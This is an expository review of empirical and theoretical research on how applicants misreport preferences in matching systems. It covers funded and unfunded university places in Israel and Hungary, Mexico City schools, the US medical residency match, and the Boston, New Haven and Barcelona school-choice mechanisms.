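Applicants pass up funding more often when they have less chance of getting it. In Israel, applicants whom no program found acceptable were more than twice as likely to misreport visibly as those whom at least one program ranked. It's hard to infer the cause from this comparison alone, because weak applicants have poor chances of funding and may also be worse at understanding the rules.

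A policy change in Hungary helps separate the two. In 2012 the government sharply cut the number of waivers in business and economics, law and the social sciences, and left most other fields largely untouched. The 2018 draft compares the change in the affected fields with the change elsewhere. Dominated choices in the affected fields more than quadrupled, and there is no reason to think that law school applicants' understanding of DA got worse at the same time.

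Other things changed in Hungarian admissions that year, and applicants may have overreacted to the news, so Shorrer and Sóvágó also compared programs on the same person's list, using only applications from before the reform. The same applicant was more likely to pass up the waiver at programs where waivers were harder to win. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2024) report this result in the published version, *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism*, and conclude that such choices respond to incentives. In the earlier draft, selectivity affected applicants with low grades and those from well-off families more, although even very poor applicants reacted about half as strongly as the well-off. The well-off have less use for a waiver, so this pattern also suggests that people take less care over a request when they expect little from it.

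The Australian data show a similar pattern. All applicants took a general ability test that did not affect admission, so Artemov and colleagues could compare people of similar ability who had different admission scores. Those with lower admission scores omitted more reduced-fee courses. Applicants with higher ability also omitted fewer, so misunderstanding probably plays some part.

Applicants in Victoria submitted a preliminary list in September, learned their scores in December and could then revise the list. After the revisions, omissions were more common but consequential omissions were rarer. Applicants seem to have found out which courses were within reach and attended to those. If they had simply learned how the system worked, both rates should have fallen.

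Hassidim and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from a laboratory experiment by the economist Shengwu Li, in which subjects ranked four cash prizes and chose in order of a random priority score. Subjects were about 37 percentage points more likely to misreport with the lowest score than with the highest. Because chance decided who got which score, differences in ability can't explain the gap. Subjects who misreported lost an average of 21 cents, in rounds that paid an average of 64 cents.

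High school applicants in Mexico City are especially likely to misjudge which schools are out of reach, because they submit their lists in March and take the exam that determines their priority in June. The city then goes through students in order of exam score, assigning each to the highest option on their list that still has a place. This is strategyproof if lists are long enough, and fewer than 2% of students use all 20 slots. *Self-Selection in School Choice* (Chen and Pereyra, 2016) studied more than 300,000 students from the 2010 match. It used a questionnaire that students filled in when they applied to identify those whose favorite was one of the prestigious high schools run by the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), about 43% of the total. A fifth of these students did not put a UNAM school first.

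Most of the students who wanted a UNAM school but left it off the top of their list would not have gotten in. But about 23% later scored high enough for at least one UNAM school, so they lost a place they wanted by not listing it first. After controlling for grades and distance, Chen and Pereyra found that students from low-income families were 8 percentage points more likely to misreport in this way than those from high-income families. The gap was 13 points among students in the bottom tenth by grades and almost zero among those in the top tenth. The official guidance probably encouraged misreporting, since it advised students to be realistic about their likely score when choosing their options.

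Chen and Pereyra estimate that if the students who mistakenly failed to list UNAM first had done so, the number of low-income students at its schools would have risen by 5.2%. That is modest compared with the whole gap between rich and poor students. *Unpacking the Socioeconomic Status Gap in Exam-Based School Admissions* (2026) attributes 83% of the gap in assignment to elite schools in Mexico City to differences in exam scores and only 6% to preferences.

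The evidence from Mexico City is also less direct than the evidence on funding. The researchers inferred each student's favorite school from a questionnaire, and any student they misread as wanting UNAM counts as having held back. A field experiment in the city, which Hassidim and colleagues describe, shows how hard it can be to tell from the lists alone whether students are holding back or want something else. The economists Bobba and Frisancho gave students a mock exam before they submitted their lists and told some of them their scores. Underconfident students who learned their scores then listed an 18% larger share of academic schools than similar students who did not. Bobba and Frisancho think the students' preferences changed because they had learned that they were suited to academic work. Hassidim and colleagues suggest that the students had wanted those schools all along and had now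 learned that they could get in.

### What the records miss

Researchers who use funding to detect misreports see only one kind of misreport. They can't tell from the records when an applicant has ranked a safe program above a favorite one, so the rates among all applicants (about 7% in Israel and 11% in Hungary) are lower bounds on misreporting. The higher rates in the table are harder to generalize because they cover only applicants who were willing to list an unfunded place, who may not be typical.

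Survey answers suggest that a large share of misreports can't be seen in the records. Hassidim and colleagues telephoned applicants after the 2015 match and reached 292 of the 444 whose lists could have contained a visible misreport. Of these, 59 (20.2%) said they had ranked some program higher or lower than their true preference. Only 18 of the 59 had misreported visibly, so the other 41 had apparently misreported in ways that don't show in the records.

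The same survey's answers can be compared with the lists respondents submitted, which is rarely possible. Of 53 respondents who had visibly misreported their preferences about funding, only 29 admitted it. Of 230 others, 12 said they had misreported when they had not. A researcher relying on the answers would have counted 41 misreporters instead of 53. The wording of a question also matters. In an anonymous survey after the 2014 match, 5% of respondents said both that their lists were truthful and that they had moved a program up because it ranked them highly. Studies of medical residency applicants depend heavily on such answers and usually have no records to check them against.

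The counts of these misreports are lower bounds only if none of the rankings reflect real tastes, and a few may. Scholarships elsewhere can carry obligations, such as working for the funder after graduation, and an applicant might prefer to pay. The Israeli scholarships had no such conditions, but someone could still dislike them for a private reason. However, someone who consistently dislikes funding should avoid it at every program. Hassidim and colleagues found 289 lists that included both the funded and unfunded versions of several programs. Applicants visibly misreported on 55 of these lists, and on 24 of the 55 they ranked the funded place higher at one program but not at another. A consistent dislike of funding can't explain these 24 lists. It could in principle explain the other 31, although nothing else suggests that so many psychology students would rather not have a scholarship.

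Shorrer and Sóvágó acknowledge that some Hungarian applicants may care about other people's outcomes or about their own self-image. A well-off applicant might leave the waiver to someone who needs it, and applicants from better-off families did pass up waivers more often. The effect of the 2012 reform doesn't rule this out, since applicants might become more generous when waivers are scarcer. But weaker students also passed up waivers more often than stronger ones, even though they were the least likely to have a waiver to give up.

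Comparing what someone reported at two different times raises a different problem, because preferences can change. In a study of New York's school match, the economist Yusuke Narita found that over 70% of students who reapplied reversed their earlier ranking. Students who reapply are presumably those most likely to have changed their minds, so the figure is weak evidence about applicants in general. But it shows that two conflicting reports can both be truthful. Comparing funded and unfunded places avoids this problem, because both appear on the same list.

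### Estimating preferences from submitted lists

Economists use submitted lists to estimate how much families value a school's quality or its distance from home, and to predict what a new admissions policy would do. If the mechanism is strategyproof, a common approach is to assume weak truth-telling, which means treating the order of each list as truthful and every school left off it as less liked than those on it.

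The assumption that applicants' lists show their true preferences fails when they leave out schools that they think won't admit them. If a student prefers medicine but doesn't list it because she expects to be rejected, a researcher concludes that she prefers nursing. The error is largest for the most selective programs, because they are out of reach for the most people. Chilean college applicants also seem to use what they know about past admission cutoffs when choosing what to list, according to *Causal Effects in Matching Mechanisms with Strategically Reported Preferences* (2023). This may be sensible, since they can list only a few programs, but it still misleads researchers. Shorrer and Sóvágó point out that in school choice the bias would exaggerate how much families care about distance. Families often have priority at schools near their homes, and they may leave out better schools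 further away because they don't expect to get in.

The misreports also complicate estimates of what a district gains by replacing IA with DA. Hassidim and colleagues note that several studies of this change divide families into those who are always truthful and those who misreport only when it benefits them. Both groups would be truthful under DA. The Israeli applicants who passed up scholarships belong to neither group, and a study that leaves such people out may misestimate the effects of the reform.

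Artemov and colleagues recommend inferring preferences from where applicants end up. If each college admits everyone above a cutoff score who wants to come, a researcher can work out which colleges an applicant could have entered. The researcher then assumes that the applicant prefers the college they got into over the others they could have entered, and assumes nothing about colleges out of reach. This approach uses less of the information in the lists, so its estimates are less precise, but harmless omissions don't bias them.

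In their 2023 article, Artemov and colleagues support this recommendation with a theoretical result about large markets. They assume that applicants may make any mistake whose expected loss shrinks toward zero as the market grows. Almost all applicants may then submit untruthful lists, yet almost all still end up at their favorite college among those that would admit them. The outcome is therefore close to what truthful lists would have produced, even though the submitted lists are a poor guide to what applicants want.

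This result requires applicants to know their scores when they apply, and colleges to rank them strictly by score. It doesn't cover New York, where lotteries break ties between students. Chen and Pereyra found avoidable losses in Mexico City, where students apply before the exam, that good information about scores might have prevented. In Hungary, mistakes that leave applicants worse off are also more common than the theory would suggest if applicants judged their chances well.

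To compare methods, Artemov and colleagues simulated a college admissions system and a reform that gave disadvantaged applicants higher priority. Predictions that assumed everyone would submit the same list after the reform gave the wrong college for 40% of applicants. Predictions that estimated preferences by assuming applicants disliked the colleges they left out were wrong for 25%, and those that estimated preferences from where applicants ended up were wrong for only 4.5%. Artemov and colleagues programmed the simulated applicants to skip out-of-reach colleges, so the errors in a real system could be quite different in size. Still, disadvantaged students who never listed a selective college because they could not get in may apply once a reform gives them a chance, and a forecast based on their old lists would underestimate how many of them apply.

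## What medical residency applicants say and do

Researchers have studied misreporting in the American residency match by asking applicants whether they ranked truthfully and by paying them to do a task that works like the match. They need these methods because they can't identify misreports from the rank lists alone, as they can for some misreports in Hungary and Israel, where applicants rank both funded and unfunded places. If a residency applicant ranks a program in Ohio above one in California, the list doesn't show whether she prefers Ohio or thinks she won't get into the California program.

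### How the match works

American medical graduates train in a specialty at a residency program, usually in a hospital. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) assigns most of them to their programs. In the 2026 match, 48,050 applicants submitted lists ranking programs, and there were 44,344 positions (NRMP, 2026).

Applicants apply directly to programs, which invite some of them to interview. Each side then ranks the other, and the resulting match is binding. Murphy (2026), in *Which factors do applicants weigh most when picking residency programs?*, reports that final-year students at American MD schools who matched in their preferred specialty applied to a median of 32 programs and ranked 13. Even a truthful list may leave out an applicant's favorite program, because she may have thought it was out of reach and never applied.

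Since 1998 NRMP has used a form of DA in which applicants propose. It is not strictly strategyproof, partly because of couples. Partners who want to train near each other can submit a joint list of pairs of programs, and NRMP (2026) counted 1,258 couples in the 2026 match. In ordinary DA, a program never has reason to reverse a rejection, because it gives up an applicant only for someone it ranks higher. With couples, a program can lose an applicant because the applicant's partner lost a place elsewhere, and the program may already have rejected people it would now want. The proof that DA is strategyproof assumes that this never happens.

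In practice the exception affects very few applicants. Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, cites simulations by Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson in which between 0 and 9 of the 20,000 to 25,000 applicants each year could have gained by misreporting. The extra fee for long lists shouldn't affect a typical applicant either. On its website, NRMP advises applicants to rank by true preference, offers tutorials on the algorithm and mentions that research on it contributed to a Nobel Prize. Many medical schools also advise their students.

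### Asking applicants about their lists

NRMP surveys applicants every year after they submit their lists and before they learn the results. For NRMP's *Charting Outcomes* (2025), 14,820 applicants responded, or 31.4% of those contacted. Murphy reports that 95% of final-year students at MD schools and 93% at osteopathic (DO) schools said they had ranked programs in order of preference. The American Medical Association's *Transition to Residency* gives the same two figures for the 2024 survey.

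The 5% of MD students who did not pick this strategy may not all have misreported, because respondents could name several strategies and a truthful applicant might have left this one out. The other 95% may not all have submitted their full true preferences either. Only 77% of the MD students said they had ranked every program they were willing to attend. More than 40% said they had included a less competitive program as a safety net, which is truthful if they ranked it in its true place but a misreport if they moved it up to be safe.

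Rees-Jones asked about truthfulness more directly in 2012. At his request, 23 medical schools forwarded a survey to their students right after the deadline for submitting lists, and 579 students completed it. Of the 558 who answered the main question, 83% said their list matched their true order of preference. The other 17% said it did not. Thirty students (5%) said they had chosen their list strategically, two said they had made a mistake, and 11% gave some other reason.

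Students gave consistent answers. When 129 of them retook the survey a week or two later, only five changed their answer about whether their list was truthful. Pressure from programs explains very little of the misreporting. The NRMP forbids programs to offer to rank applicants highly in return for a high ranking. Only 16 respondents said that a program had made such an offer, and only three of those 16 had misreported.

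Most of the students who ranked strategically described how they had changed their top four programs. Of these 27, 15 put some other program above their favorite, and five only swapped their third and fourth choices. Rees-Jones proves a limit on how much such changes can cost under a strategyproof mechanism. Let M be the program that a student would get with a truthful list, and M′ the one that the false list brings, with everyone else's reports unchanged. Then:

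- By the student's true preferences, M is at least as good as M′, because the truth is a best report.
- On the false list, M′ stands at least as high as M. A hypothetical student for whom that list was truthful could not gain by lying either.

Suppose a student prefers A, B, C and D in that order, but submits A, C, B, D. If she would have matched to B with her true list, she can match to B or C with the false one, but never D. A student can lose by misreporting only if she matches to a program that she falsely ranked above the one her true list would have gotten her.

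Students with better grades and test scores were less likely to say they had ranked strategically. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on an index of academic ability were 2 percentage points less likely to say so, a large difference relative to the average of 5%. Men and applicants to competitive specialties reported more strategic ranking, but the evidence for these differences is weaker.

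### What applicants mean by their true preferences

The 11% who gave other reasons are harder to classify. Many of them mentioned location, family or a partner. A student might think the best program is in Chicago but rank one in Boston first because her partner works there. She may well say that her list doesn't show her true preferences. But she would choose Boston if both programs offered her a place, so her list is truthful in the economist's sense. Location is a common consideration, named by 89% of the MD students in NRMP's 2025 survey.

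The answers support this reading. Students gave other reasons most often when they were entering the match as a couple (25% of only 36 students) or were in a long-term relationship (17%), compared with 7% of single students. Rees-Jones therefore focuses on the 5% who said they ranked strategically, which is a clearer sign of misunderstanding. A better question might have been which program the student would choose if every program on the list made an offer.

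Rees-Jones also checked the answers against students' expectations. For each of their top four programs, students predicted on a scale from 1 to 100 how good their life would be overall, how satisfied they would be with it, and how happy they would feel on a typical day. Students who rank truthfully should usually put programs with higher predictions higher on their lists. Rees-Jones estimates that if one program scored a standard deviation higher than another for life overall, students who claimed to be truthful would rank it higher 80% of the time, compared with 67% for students who said they ranked strategically and 62% for those with other reasons. The other two predictions showed gaps in the same direction, but for the strategic group those gaps could be due to chance.

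The self-reports evidently contain some information about behavior, but this check can't show whether students with other reasons misreported. A student who gives up some of her own happiness for her partner's career will also have a list that fits her predictions poorly, even if it is exactly the list she wants. Rees-Jones found similar gaps when he used other features of the programs, including location and how desirable each was for the student's partner. This test assumes that truthful and untruthful students give those features the same relative weights, which is doubtful if the untruthful group includes many people who rank by a partner's wishes.

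In *Misunderstanding the Match* (2020), Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues surveyed 175 third-year students at the University of Wisconsin's medical school about hypothetical situations, and 140 responded. 23% said they would move a program down their own list if it had ranked them low, and 6% said they would move a program up if it had ranked them at the top. Students gave similar answers when asked what a classmate should do. Schnapp and colleagues attribute these changes to misunderstanding, because a program's opinion of an applicant shouldn't affect how much the applicant wants to go there.

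A program's interest in an applicant might change how much she likes the program. Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2021), in *Response to “Misunderstanding the Match”*, agreed that people tend to like those who like them, and that a program may know where it has the most to offer an applicant, such as suitable mentors or research. An applicant who moves an enthusiastic program up her list may have changed her mind about it rather than misreported her preferences. The same may be true of applicants in two earlier surveys that Schnapp and colleagues cite, in which 23% of applicants across several specialties and 51% of emergency medicine applicants said they had changed their lists after hearing from programs.

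That explanation accounts less well for the 63% of Wisconsin students who said their perceived competitiveness would influence their lists at least moderately. But they were a year away from ranking programs, and some may have been thinking about where to apply.

### A paid version of the match

Rees-Jones and Skowronek assigned preferences to students, so they did not have to decide what counts as a true preference. Twenty-five medical schools forwarded the survey to graduating students just after the 2017 deadline for submitting real lists. The analysis covers 1,714 students, about half of those contacted.

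Each student ranked five made-up residency programs with ten places each, competing with 49 simulated applicants. The best program paid a $50 gift card, the next $25, and the others $15, $10 and $7.50. A student who matched nowhere got $5. A table listed these payments and the average test score of the people each program admitted, which ranged from the 80th percentile at the best program to the 20th at the worst. Each student also received a random test score. Programs considered other factors too, so every student had some chance at every program, and any list except all five programs in order of payment lowered a student's expected earnings. Students read that the standard NRMP algorithm would decide the match. The instructions linked to NRMP's training materials but did not explain the algorithm further.

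Of the 1,714 students, 399 (23.3%) misreported their preferences. About 15% of all students ranked all five programs but in the wrong order, 7% left programs out but kept the rest in order, and 2% left programs out and put the rest in the wrong order. The students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, and the others earned $22.80. This was partly because students with low assigned scores earned less and also misreported more, but there was still a gap between students with similar scores. The gap was widest among those with high scores, who could lose the most money by misreporting.

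The table gives the change in the truth-telling rate associated with each predictor, in percentage points.

| Predictor | On its own | With the other predictors held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned test score, one standard deviation higher | +4 | similar |
| Raven's matrices score, one standard deviation higher | +3 | similar |
| Overestimated own rank on Raven's matrices | +2 (not significant) | +8 |
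| Advice from the NRMP website | +12 | +10 |
| Advice from medical school | +8 | +4 (not significant) |
| Advice from other students | +4 | −1 (not significant) |
| Advice from other sources | +9 | +7 |
| Trusted programs to rank applicants by quality | −5 | similar |

Misreporting fell from 29% in the second-lowest tenth of scores to 14% in the second-highest. Because the scores were assigned at random, having a low score must have caused some of the misreporting. Students who did better on Raven's matrices were more truthful, but the opposite was true among the parents and students in Colchester.

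Overconfident students misreported less than other students with similar scores on the matrices, which is surprising because overconfidence usually leads to worse decisions. Rees-Jones and Skowronek suggest that overconfident students think they are in a stronger position than they are, and students in strong positions misreport less. Overconfidence barely predicts truth-telling when scores on the matrices are ignored, because the students who overestimated themselves also tended to do badly on them.

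The results for advice are only correlations. Students who read the NRMP website may be more careful in general, so sending others there might help less than the table suggests. A substantial part of the advice students said they had heard was wrong.

Distrust explains few of the misreports. About 97% of students trusted the NRMP to run the algorithm honestly. The 63% who did not trust other students to rank truthfully were no less truthful themselves, which makes sense under DA. Students who trusted the programs were less truthful, which is harder to explain. Rees-Jones and Skowronek also tested whether people rank a likely match highly to avoid disappointment. They asked a random half of the students beforehand where they expected to match, but asking made no difference.

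### Comparing the answers with the task

Of the students who said they had misreported in the real match, 33.0% also misreported in the task, compared with 22.6% of the other students. These rates imply that only about 110 of the 1,714 students admitted to misreporting in the real match, and that roughly nine in ten of those who misreported in the task had said their real lists were truthful.

Some of those students probably did misreport in the real match without realizing it or without wanting to say so. Medical students are told repeatedly to be truthful, which gives them a reason to hide a misreport. Among the Israeli psychology applicants, only about half of those with a visible misreport admitted one. Behavior in the task was also linked to behavior in the real match. Students who misreported in the task had submitted shorter real lists, which NRMP warns against. Of the students who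 expected to get the program they had listed first in the real match, 75% were truthful in the task, compared with 80% of the others, as one would expect if some had listed an attainable program first instead of the one they most wanted.

The task could overstate misreporting in the real match, because students may have been less careful with a list worth at most $50 than with one that decided their careers. It could also understate misreporting, because students could simply copy the order of the payments, as in the laboratory. A real applicant has to form her preferences over months of interviews, and may talk herself out of a program that seems unlikely to take her. The 23% rate is therefore better evidence that many applicants don't understand the incentives than of how many real lists are false.

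Stronger students misreported less in both the survey and the task. In the task, applicants who scored one standard deviation higher on the medical school admission test were 5 percentage points more likely to tell the truth. In the 2012 survey, 7% of men and 4% of women said they had ranked strategically, but in the task women were 8 percentage points more likely than men to misreport. The survey difference is based on only 30 people and may be due to chance, while the difference in the task is too large to be explained that way. Men may also be more willing to describe what they did as strategy, in which case anyone relying on a survey would misjudge which group needs better advice.

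## School districts that used the Boston mechanism

Under immediate acceptance (IA), unlike deferred acceptance (DA), a family can get a better school by misreporting its preferences than by reporting them truthfully. Researchers who study districts that used IA therefore want to know which families misreport, whether they do it well, and how much worse off truthful families are as a result of not misreporting.

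### Boston before 2005

Boston used the Boston mechanism to assign more than 75,000 students to schools between 1999 and 2005. Families could list up to five schools. Children with a sibling at a school had priority there, and children within walking distance had priority for half of the seats. A lottery broke ties between children with the same priority.

In October 2003, after a *Boston Globe* article about this system's weaknesses, the district invited four economists to a meeting. In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006), the economists recall that staff at first doubted that parents misreported their preferences. When the economists asked which elementary school was the most popular, staff named the Lyndon. The economists then asked whether every family nearby ranked it first, and staff replied that of course they didn't, because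 you couldn't get into the Lyndon without priority.

The West Zone Parents Group, which had about 180 members, met before each admissions season to discuss how to rank schools. In its minutes from October 2003, the group recommended either listing an undersubscribed school first, or gambling on a popular school and putting a "safe" one second. Members emailed each other about which schools were gaining in popularity and how many siblings would take up seats. The district also told families in its own guide to consider less popular schools if they wanted a better chance at their "first choice".

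The group's advice about second choices follows from how IA assigns seats. If more students list a school first than it has seats, the school is oversubscribed and fills up in the first round, so nobody who lists it second can get in. A student who lists it second also loses the chance to win a seat at another school in the second round. Listing an oversubscribed school second is therefore a mistake whatever the family's preferences are, and researchers can find it in the records without knowing those preferences. A truthful family makes this mistake whenever its two favorite schools are both oversubscribed.

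Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues counted how often families made it in the 2001–02 school year.

| Entering grade | Applicants | Listed two oversubscribed schools first and second | Of these, unassigned | Unassigned only because of the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 3,326 | 715 (21%) | 174 | 10 |
| Sixth | 5,429 | 1,412 (26%) | 404 | 7 |
| Ninth | 6,380 | 783 (12%) | 204 | 46 |
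| Total | 15,135 | 2,910 (19%) | 782 | 63 |

Among students who listed two oversubscribed schools at the top, 27% got no school on their list, and the district placed them elsewhere. Fewer than 2% of the other students had this outcome. The mistake explains only part of the gap, because students who want popular schools are more likely to miss out under any mechanism, and many of the other students had a guaranteed place at a school they already attended.

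The last column measures the harm more directly. It counts 63 students who would have gotten a school further down their list if they had deleted their second choice. They make up 8% of the 782 unassigned students in this group and well under 1% of all applicants. The count is a minimum because it leaves out students who got a lower choice than they could have had. If the unassigned students had deleted their first choice instead, 308 of them would have gotten a listed school, but some may have thought the risk was worth taking for their favorite.

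Other families avoided the mistake of listing a popular school second. The Lyndon had 50 seats, and 151 students listed it first but only 45 listed it second. At the Quincy, another popular elementary school, the numbers were 187 and 35. Other schools in the Lyndon's zone had a much smaller drop, from 839 first choices to 655 second choices. Many students who listed the Lyndon first did not live near it, so its sharp drop probably wasn't due to the school appealing only to its neighbors.

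The drop was also small at popular schools that admitted students from the whole city. The Timilty middle school had 263 seats, and 618 students listed it first. Another 536 listed it second and had no chance of getting in. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that parents' groups shared information about neighborhood schools, while families applying to citywide schools had no such group to warn them.

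The district's superintendent, Thomas Payzant, recommended a strategyproof mechanism in May 2005. He argued that families should be able to list their true choices without risk, and that the change would reduce the harm to parents who did not strategize well. At a public hearing in June, one father said he had to tell parents who called him for advice, "don't make your first choice your first choice." A community task force had earlier recommended top trading cycles (TTC), but district officials were uneasy about letting families trade priorities, especially sibling priorities. In July the School Committee voted for DA.

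The economists had also checked what would happen if families kept submitting the same lists out of habit. With the 2001–02 kindergarten lists, DA would have given 73.7% of students their listed first choice, compared with 77.9% in a simulation of IA. The district therefore risked little even if parents took years to trust the new mechanism.

### Sincere and sophisticated families

The leader of the West Zone Parents Group opposed the reform and, at the hearing, asked the district to keep the algorithm and give parents more resources to make informed choices. Pathak and Sönmez (2008) offer an explanation for this opposition in *Leveling the Playing Field*. In their model, some families are sincere and always report their true preferences. The rest are sophisticated, and in a Nash equilibrium each of them submits the list that serves it best given everyone else's lists.

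The three students from the first comparison of IA and DA illustrate the argument. Suppose student 2 is sincere and the other two are sophisticated. Under IA, students 1 and 3 get their first choices, A and B, by reporting truthfully. Student 2 ends up at C but would have gotten the seat at B under DA.

Pathak and Sönmez prove that this happens in general. They alter each school's priority order by moving the sincere students who do not rank the school first behind all the sophisticated students. Among the students moved, those who rank the school second come ahead of those who rank it third, and so on. The equilibrium outcomes of IA are exactly the assignments that leave no wanted seat empty and have no justified envy under these altered priorities. In the example, B's order changes from 1, 2, 3 to 1, 3, 2.

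Every sophisticated student therefore does at least as well in the best equilibrium of IA as under DA, and sophisticated families have no incentive to teach others. If student 2 learns to list B first, student 2 gets B and student 3 drops to C. When every family is sophisticated, none can do better under IA than under DA, so the group's opposition makes sense only if it expected others to remain sincere.

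Some sincere students can gain under IA, because a student who lists a school first moves ahead of sincere students who list it second and may get a seat that DA would have given to one of them. The result for sophisticated families assumes that they can coordinate on the best equilibrium if there are several, although Pathak and Sönmez found in simulations that most Boston students would get the same school in any equilibrium.

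A more serious limitation is that the model assumes each school ranks students in a strict order that everyone knows. In most districts, large groups of students have the same priority and a lottery separates them. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, study large markets of this kind and find that almost any pattern is possible. Many sincere students may prefer IA, and many sophisticated ones may prefer DA. Some groups may even benefit from being sincere if others know that they are, presumably because rivals then avoid the schools they will apply to. The fairness argument therefore explains how IA can benefit informed families by harming uninformed ones, but theory alone can't determine how many of a district's sincere families lose.

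### Detecting strategic reports

The Boston records show one kind of mistake, but not how many families misreported. To detect misreports more generally, researchers look for something that changes a family's chances at a school without changing how much the family likes it.

Families who live just inside a school's priority area have a better chance of admission than families just outside it, but both live about equally far from the school and should like it about equally. If the share of families who list the school first jumps at the boundary, the priority is the likely reason. Agarwal and Somaini (2018), in *Demand Analysis using Strategic Reports*, used this comparison in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and found evidence of strategic behavior.

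They then estimated what the families really wanted. About 83% of students got the school they had listed first, but only an estimated 72% got their true favorite, because students avoided listing competitive schools. Chen and Sönmez had warned that Cambridge's high share of first choices might hide such disappointments, and the estimated difference is 11 percentage points. The estimate assumes that families choose their lists well, which the evidence from New Haven calls into question.

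Barcelona also gave priority to families in a school's neighborhood, and the city unexpectedly changed how it defined neighborhoods. This changed the schools where each family had priority, but not the location of homes or schools. If families were listing their true favorites, the new boundaries should have had little effect on their lists. Calsamiglia and Güell (2018), in *Priorities in school choice*, used the change to show that a large fraction of families systematically listed a school where they had high priority as their first choice.

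An earlier version of the study, *The Illusion of School Choice* (Güell and Calsamiglia, 2014), reported that the resulting assignment was not very different from sending children to a neighborhood school. Many families in Barcelona listed a nearby school only to avoid the risk of asking for another one, so an official who read the lists as true preferences might have wrongly concluded that most families wanted a school nearby.

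These two methods show that families respond to priorities, but not which families understand the system. To identify them in Wake County, North Carolina, the economists Umut Dur, Robert Hammond and Thayer Morrill used records of visits to the district's school choice website. They treated students who visited several times as sophisticated and those who visited only once as sincere. A repeat visitor may be paying closer attention to the competition, but could also be undecided or anxious. The measure works only if people who look for information come to understand the system better, and in New Haven they did not.

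### What families in New Haven believed

Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2020), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, asked families which schools they wanted and what they thought their chances of admission were. Their team interviewed 417 parents and guardians at home in New Haven, Connecticut. The children had just finished eighth grade and could have listed up to four high schools. The district changed its mechanism slightly between the two rounds of interviews, in 2015 and 2017. Both versions worked much like IA, and in simulations they gave different placements to only about 1% of students.

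Among families who had submitted an application, 32% had listed a school other than their favorite first. Many of them seem to have strategized badly, since in almost half of these cases the school they listed first was harder to get into than their favorite would have been.

How often schools were listed first also didn't reflect how popular they were. Co-op Arts, an arts school, was the favorite of 19.2% of students but was listed first on only 10.9% of applications. Engineering & Science was the favorite of 10.5% but was listed first on 21.6%.

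The interviewers showed each parent two hypothetical applications and asked them to estimate the chance of admission to the first and second school on each. Kapor and colleagues compared these estimates with the true chances, which they calculated by running the mechanism on many resampled sets of applications. The estimates were too high or too low by an average of 37 percentage points.

Parents' biggest misunderstanding was about how the order of their list affected admission. On average, they underestimated the chance of getting into a first-listed school by 12 percentage points and overestimated the chance at a second-listed school by 30. The chances fell steeply from first to second place, but parents thought they hardly changed. When asked a three-option question about whether listing a school second lowers the chance of admission, 21% answered correctly, fewer than would have by guessing.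 Even so, only 5% called the process difficult.

The official information did not help much either. About 89% of households had used at least one official source, such as the school catalog, a choice fair or a counselor, but households that had used a given source were hardly more accurate than those that had not.

Families acted on these beliefs. Among families with the same true chances of admission, the most optimistic quarter were 17 percentage points more likely to list their favorite school first than the least optimistic quarter. Once beliefs were taken into account, the true chances did not predict whether families listed their favorite first. Families also considered how much they stood to lose. In 2017, 24% of those who strongly preferred their favorite to their second choice listed another school first, compared with 39% of those with a weak preference.

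These results are odd, because a parent who thinks that a school's position on the list doesn't affect admission has no reason to move the favorite down. Some parents may have known that they were supposed to be strategic without knowing why. Kapor and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 32% may also be survey errors. The interviews took place after families had learned their placements, and only 72% of applicants correctly recalled which school they had listed first. But the placements had no detectable effect on parents' reported preferences or beliefs, and the main results hold when the analysis includes only parents who remembered their first choice.

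### Whether families do better under IA or DA

IA has the advantage of letting families express how strongly they prefer one school to another, which DA does not, although the case for DA seems strong if so many families misreport badly under IA. A family that lists a popular school first under IA gives up some of its chance at other schools, so only families who care a great deal about the popular school will want to list it first.

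Suppose three students compete for three schools with one seat each, and a lottery decides between them. All three value A at 10 and C at 0, but students 1 and 2 value B at 2, while student 3 values it at 8. Under DA everyone reports their true order of A, B, C, so each student has a one-in-three chance at each school. Under IA, student 3 does best by listing B first and getting it for certain. Students 1 and 2 then each have an even chance at A, and the loser goes to C. All three students are better off on average than under DA.

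Now suppose two of them have mistaken beliefs. Student 1 thinks A is out of reach and lists B first. Student 3 thinks B will still be available in the second round and lists A first. Student 1 gets B. Students 2 and 3 compete for A, and the loser goes to C.

| Average value to | DA | IA, everyone informed | IA, students 1 and 3 mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Student 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
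| Student 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 18 | 12 |

Whether IA or DA is better for a district therefore depends on how well informed its families are. Researchers who assumed that most families are well informed have tended to favor IA. Agarwal and Somaini estimate that if students in Cambridge behave optimally, the average student prefers IA to DA by the equivalent of living 0.08 miles (about 130 meters) closer to school. The advantage is smaller if students' beliefs are biased, and DA is better if students report truthfully under IA.

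*Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices*, by Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell, uses a model of Barcelona that allows for families with different levels of sophistication. It estimates that replacing IA with DA would cost the average family the equivalent of €1,020, while replacing it with TTC would bring a gain of €460. TTC is also strategyproof, so these estimates are evidence against DA in Barcelona, not against strategyproof mechanisms in general. In a study of Beijing, the economist YingHua He also found IA better than DA on average.

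Researchers in studies like these have to infer families' preferences from lists that may be strategic. Monique de Haan and colleagues avoided this problem in Amsterdam by surveying students about their preferences. Students gave each school points, with 100 for their favorite. The points measure how strongly a student prefers one school to another, without assuming anything about how well the student strategizes. But because everyone's favorite gets 100, the points can't be used to tell whether one student cares more than another about getting a first choice. The survey also did not ask students what they thought their chances of admission were.

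The New Haven study has data on both preferences and beliefs, and its results reverse the usual comparison. Kapor and colleagues measured how much better off families were than if they had only their outside options, such as the neighborhood school, and expressed the gain in miles of travel saved. They compared three situations:

- With the actual mechanism and families' actual beliefs, the average gain was worth 14.4 miles.
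- With DA and truthful reports, it would have been 18.3 miles.
- With the actual mechanism and fully informed families, it would have been 18.9 miles.

The last of these is the benchmark of informed equilibrium play, in which every family knows its true chance of admission with each list it could submit, given everyone else's informed choices, and picks the list with the best expected result. Families' actual welfare was 24% below this benchmark. Informed play is also slightly better than DA, by about half a mile, which is what families would gain from being able to express how strongly they prefer each school if none of them made mistakes.

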